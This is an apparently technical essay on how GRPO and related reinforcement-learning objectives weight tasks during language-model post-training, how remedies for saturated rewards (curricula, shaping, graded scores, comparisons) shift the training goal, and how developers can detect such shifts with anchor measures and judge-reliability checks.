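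Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the plain average. If the model can learn to solve every question, a pass rate of 1 on each maximizes all of the functions. They compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, which usually lead to similar classifiers given enough data.

The choice of objective matters when the model can't solve everything and questions compete. Suppose a model passes question A 50% of the time and question B 99% of the time, and an update would raise A by three points but lower B by one. The average pass rate and the average of log p both rise. But the idealized GRPO objective gains 0.060 from A and loses 0.083 from B, so by that measure the update makes the model worse. With groups of eight, the gain is about 0.056 and the loss only 0.026, so the update would count as an improvement.

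Competition of this kind occurs in practice. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model to maximize its chance of at least one success in eight attempts. This goal gives a question with pass rate p a weight of 8(1 − p)⁷, which is 3.8 when p is 0.1 and 0.06 when p is 0.5. On any single question, the chance of success within eight attempts rises exactly when the pass rate rises, so this goal never conflicts with improving first-attempt success there. Over five training runs, however, success within eight attempts on held-out problems rose by 1.65 points while first-attempt success fell by 2.40 points, from 70.1% to 67.7%. The extra weight on hard questions had changed the model in ways that made it worse on easier ones.

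Experiments that change only the weights have had mixed results. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, which moves the goal toward log p. Two Qwen3 models trained this way for 1,000 steps matched or beat GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, they were also more likely than both the GRPO-trained and untrained models to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. But in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), changes to the normalization made little difference to a 1-billion-parameter model over 80 steps. The best variant gained 0.3 and 1.8 points with two random seeds, about the size of the difference between the seeds.

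Training length and the starting point may explain the disagreement. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) trained a model that initially solved 2.5% of its problems. Weights that favored hard problems brought it to about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO, but the gap appeared only after 150 to 200 steps. For models that already solved 30% to 40% at the start, the weights made no meaningful difference. None of these experiments started with mostly solved problems, so they provide little evidence about how the weights perform when success rates are near 100%.

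### What a remedy can alter

A fix can change the estimate of the goal, the weight of each task, the mix of tasks, the criterion for success, or the opponents. Each kind of change preserves the original goal under a different condition.

A fix preserves the goal if it leaves the average update unchanged or scales it by the same constant for every task. Okonkwo and colleagues prove that dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose rewards are all the same, only rescales GRPO's objective, since those groups contributed nothing to the update. Sampling more rollouts per question only reduces noise under REINFORCE, but under GRPO it also changes how tasks are weighted, and so changes the goal. Adding wrong solutions written on request changes the goal too, unless the trainer corrects for how rarely the policy would have written them unprompted. A fix that preserves the goal may still not produce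 a useful update. For example, padding the rewards with zeros on problems the policy always solves leaves the goal unchanged but adds noise.

Changing the task weights doesn't change which model is best, as long as every weight is positive and the model can master every task. If it can't, the new weights may favor a different compromise between tasks. Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the standard deviation is the only step in GRPO's advantage calculation that changes the goal in this way. They calculate that on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems, the division raises the share of the weight on very easy and very hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%.

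Heckel and colleagues point out that with graded rewards, GRPO doesn't maximize any function of the average reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, the average determines the standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation amounts to weighting each task based on its average. Graded scores with the same average can have very different spreads, so GRPO can weight equally difficult tasks differently, and tie-breakers in the reward can become as influential as correctness.

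Changing the mix of tasks works much like changing the weights. Okonkwo and colleagues write that "every sampler is an objective". By their analysis, a GRPO curriculum that strongly prefers problems with a 50% pass rate approximately maximizes the number of problems the model solves more than half the time. A fall from 99% to 90% on an old problem has almost no effect on that objective. The developers of Kimi 1.5, a language model, sampled problems in proportion to their failure rate. According to *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), this has the same effect as adding a term to GRPO's objective that is largest at a pass rate of 50%.

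A trainer can undo the change by dividing each task's update by the task's chance of being selected. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes a method that selects problems in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards, then divides each update by that standard deviation. A problem with a 50% pass rate comes up five times as often as one with a 99% pass rate, but each appearance counts one fifth as much, so training still optimizes the plain average. The correction is approximate in practice because the method estimates the standard deviations from old results.

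The correction also has to vary between tasks, and even then it can't restore a task that the curriculum never selects. *VI-CuRL* (2026) keeps only the problems on which the model is most confident and divides the whole objective by the share it kept. This restores the objective's size but not its original mix of problems, and the paper acknowledges that the method optimizes a biased distribution in exchange for less noise.

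### Changing the criterion or the opponents

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews *potential-based shaping*, a classical rule for adding a reward safely. The designer chooses a function Φ(s) that estimates how promising each state s is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Whatever Φ is, the policies that were best without the extra reward are still best with it.

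The rule works because the intermediate values of Φ cancel when the shaping rewards are summed. With no discount, the sum is Φ(end) − Φ(start). *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for tasks of finite length, Φ must be zero in every final state. Every attempt at the same task then gets the same total shaping reward, −Φ(start), so the ranking of the attempts can't change.

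When a reward is saturated and GRPO receives one total reward per attempt, a shaping reward that follows the rule cannot restore the signal, because it adds the same amount to every attempt and GRPO subtracts the mean. A bonus that separates two correct answers must therefore break the rule. It changes the goal by making one answer better than the other, which may be what the developers want. Intermediate rewards can still help when the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately.

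*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes how rewards that don't follow the rule can go wrong. A bonus given at every step can favor long attempts or make it worthwhile to delay finishing, and even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempts score best.

Requiring success on all of k attempts is a milder change of criterion, because a pass rate of 1 is still the best result on every task. But it changes how much gains on different tasks count. With eight attempts, a small gain in a task's pass rate p has a weight of 8p⁷, which is 7.5 at a pass rate of 0.99 and 0.06 at 0.5. Training on this standard would therefore weight a gain on the nearly solved task about 120 times as heavily as an equal gain on the other. Replacing a rubric's criteria is a larger change, because a criterion removed from the reward no longer counts.

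If strength lies on one scale, as in the Bradley–Terry model, replacing the opponent changes the size of the gaps between attempts but not their order. An attempt of strength s beats an opponent of strength d with probability σ(s − d), which always rises with s, so the stronger of two attempts has the better chance against any opponent. The order can change too if attempts have particular strengths against particular opponents, as with two attackers that each break a different defender. Keeping some old opponents in the pool means that attempts still get credit for beating them.

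### Where each remedy tends to go wrong

The table lists the most likely distortion for each remedy in each setting. For attack search, only the novelty entry has direct experimental support, from Beutel and colleagues' work on diversity rewards. The other three are predictions based on how the remedies work.

| Remedy | Training against a reward | Search for attacks | Capability benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
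| Better-matched tasks | Skills from solved tasks fade unnoticed | The search neglects serious failures that are already easy to trigger | Faulty questions pile up among those that models fail |
| Rising thresholds | The model stops meeting criteria that no longer count | Repeatable attacks crowd out rare but severe ones | Consistency replaces breadth, and old scores are no longer comparable |
| Graded scores | A tie-breaker takes over once every answer is correct | Novelty displaces severity | The grader's taste decides the ranking |
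| Comparisons between attempts | Chance differences between equal attempts get full-sized updates | The attacker specializes in the current defender's weaknesses | The ranking depends on opponents and on what voters like |

A distortion in training changes the model itself, while a distorted benchmark mainly misleads its readers until developers start to optimize for it. A change to a leaderboard is also easier to undo, since its maintainers can often recalculate the ranking from stored results, whereas a trainer would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

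### How to tell whether the goal has moved

Before they introduce the remedy, developers can freeze an *anchor measure*, a fixed set of tasks that is scored by the old criterion and judge and plays no part in training or task selection. It should include tasks the model has already solved, because a remedy that shifts the focus of training is most likely to harm performance on those. It also has to be large enough to detect a small drop. A fall from 99% to 97% is about 2.3 standard errors on 500 tasks but only about one on 100.

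The experiment by Barakat and colleagues shows why an anchor is useful. The quantity they trained for improved, and only the first-attempt score on the same held-out problems showed the harm. They also found an earlier warning sign by comparing the directions in parameter space that would most improve each measure. By the first checkpoint, at step 125, the two directions already pointed slightly against each other, but first-attempt accuracy had fallen by only 0.3 points, which would have been easy to dismiss as noise.

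Before training starts, developers can also calculate whether a model that is perfect under the old criterion would still get the best score. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and developers add a bonus of 0.1 for short correct solutions. A model that always writes long, correct solutions averages 1. A model that always writes short solutions and is right 95% of the time averages 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045. The less reliable model scores higher, even though no wrong answer scores above a correct one. If no model can be both brief and always right, the bonus would have to be below about 0.053 for the always-correct model to score higher.

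Thrampoulidis and colleagues examine a reward that can fail this test even with a single question. To discourage overfitting, they add λ times the entropy of the result to GRPO's objective. Entropy is highest when a model passes half the time. For small λ, a pass rate of 100% is still best. They say this changes at a λ of about 1.5, but by their formula a second, lower peak first appears there, and it doesn't exceed the objective's value at 100% until λ reaches about 1.85. At λ = 2, the best pass rate is about 76%, so a model that never failed would score worse than one that failed a quarter of the time.

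The same test applies to benchmarks. If faulty test cases reject correct code, a perfect programmer can score lower than a model that memorized the expected fixes. Even an objective that a perfect model would maximize can cause problems when getting better at some tasks makes a model worse at others. A perfect model has the highest chance of success within eight attempts, but training a real model to maximize that chance made it less accurate on the first attempt.

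The last check is whether the restored differences repeat. Developers can have the judge score the same attempts again without access to its first verdicts. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, the correlation between the scores estimates

Var(real) / (Var(real) + Var(noise)),

the share of the variation that isn't random. The sample should come from the nearly tied attempts that the remedy was supposed to separate. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If real quality has a standard deviation of 0.2 across all attempts, the correlation is 0.94. Among the best attempts, where it might be only 0.02, the correlation falls to 0.14. A judge can therefore look very reliable overall and still produce mostly noise at the top.

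For comparisons, developers can count how often the judge picks the same winner twice. If it chooses the response it usually prefers with probability w, two independent verdicts agree with probability w² + (1 − w)². That is 50% for a judge that chooses at random, 58% for w = 0.7 and 82% for w = 0.9. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so even 58% agreement could probably be distinguished from chance.

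Repeating a judgment with the same judge detects noise but not bias. A judge that always favors the longer answer would give the same verdict both times, so some of the second verdicts should come from a different kind of judge or from people who know the subject.
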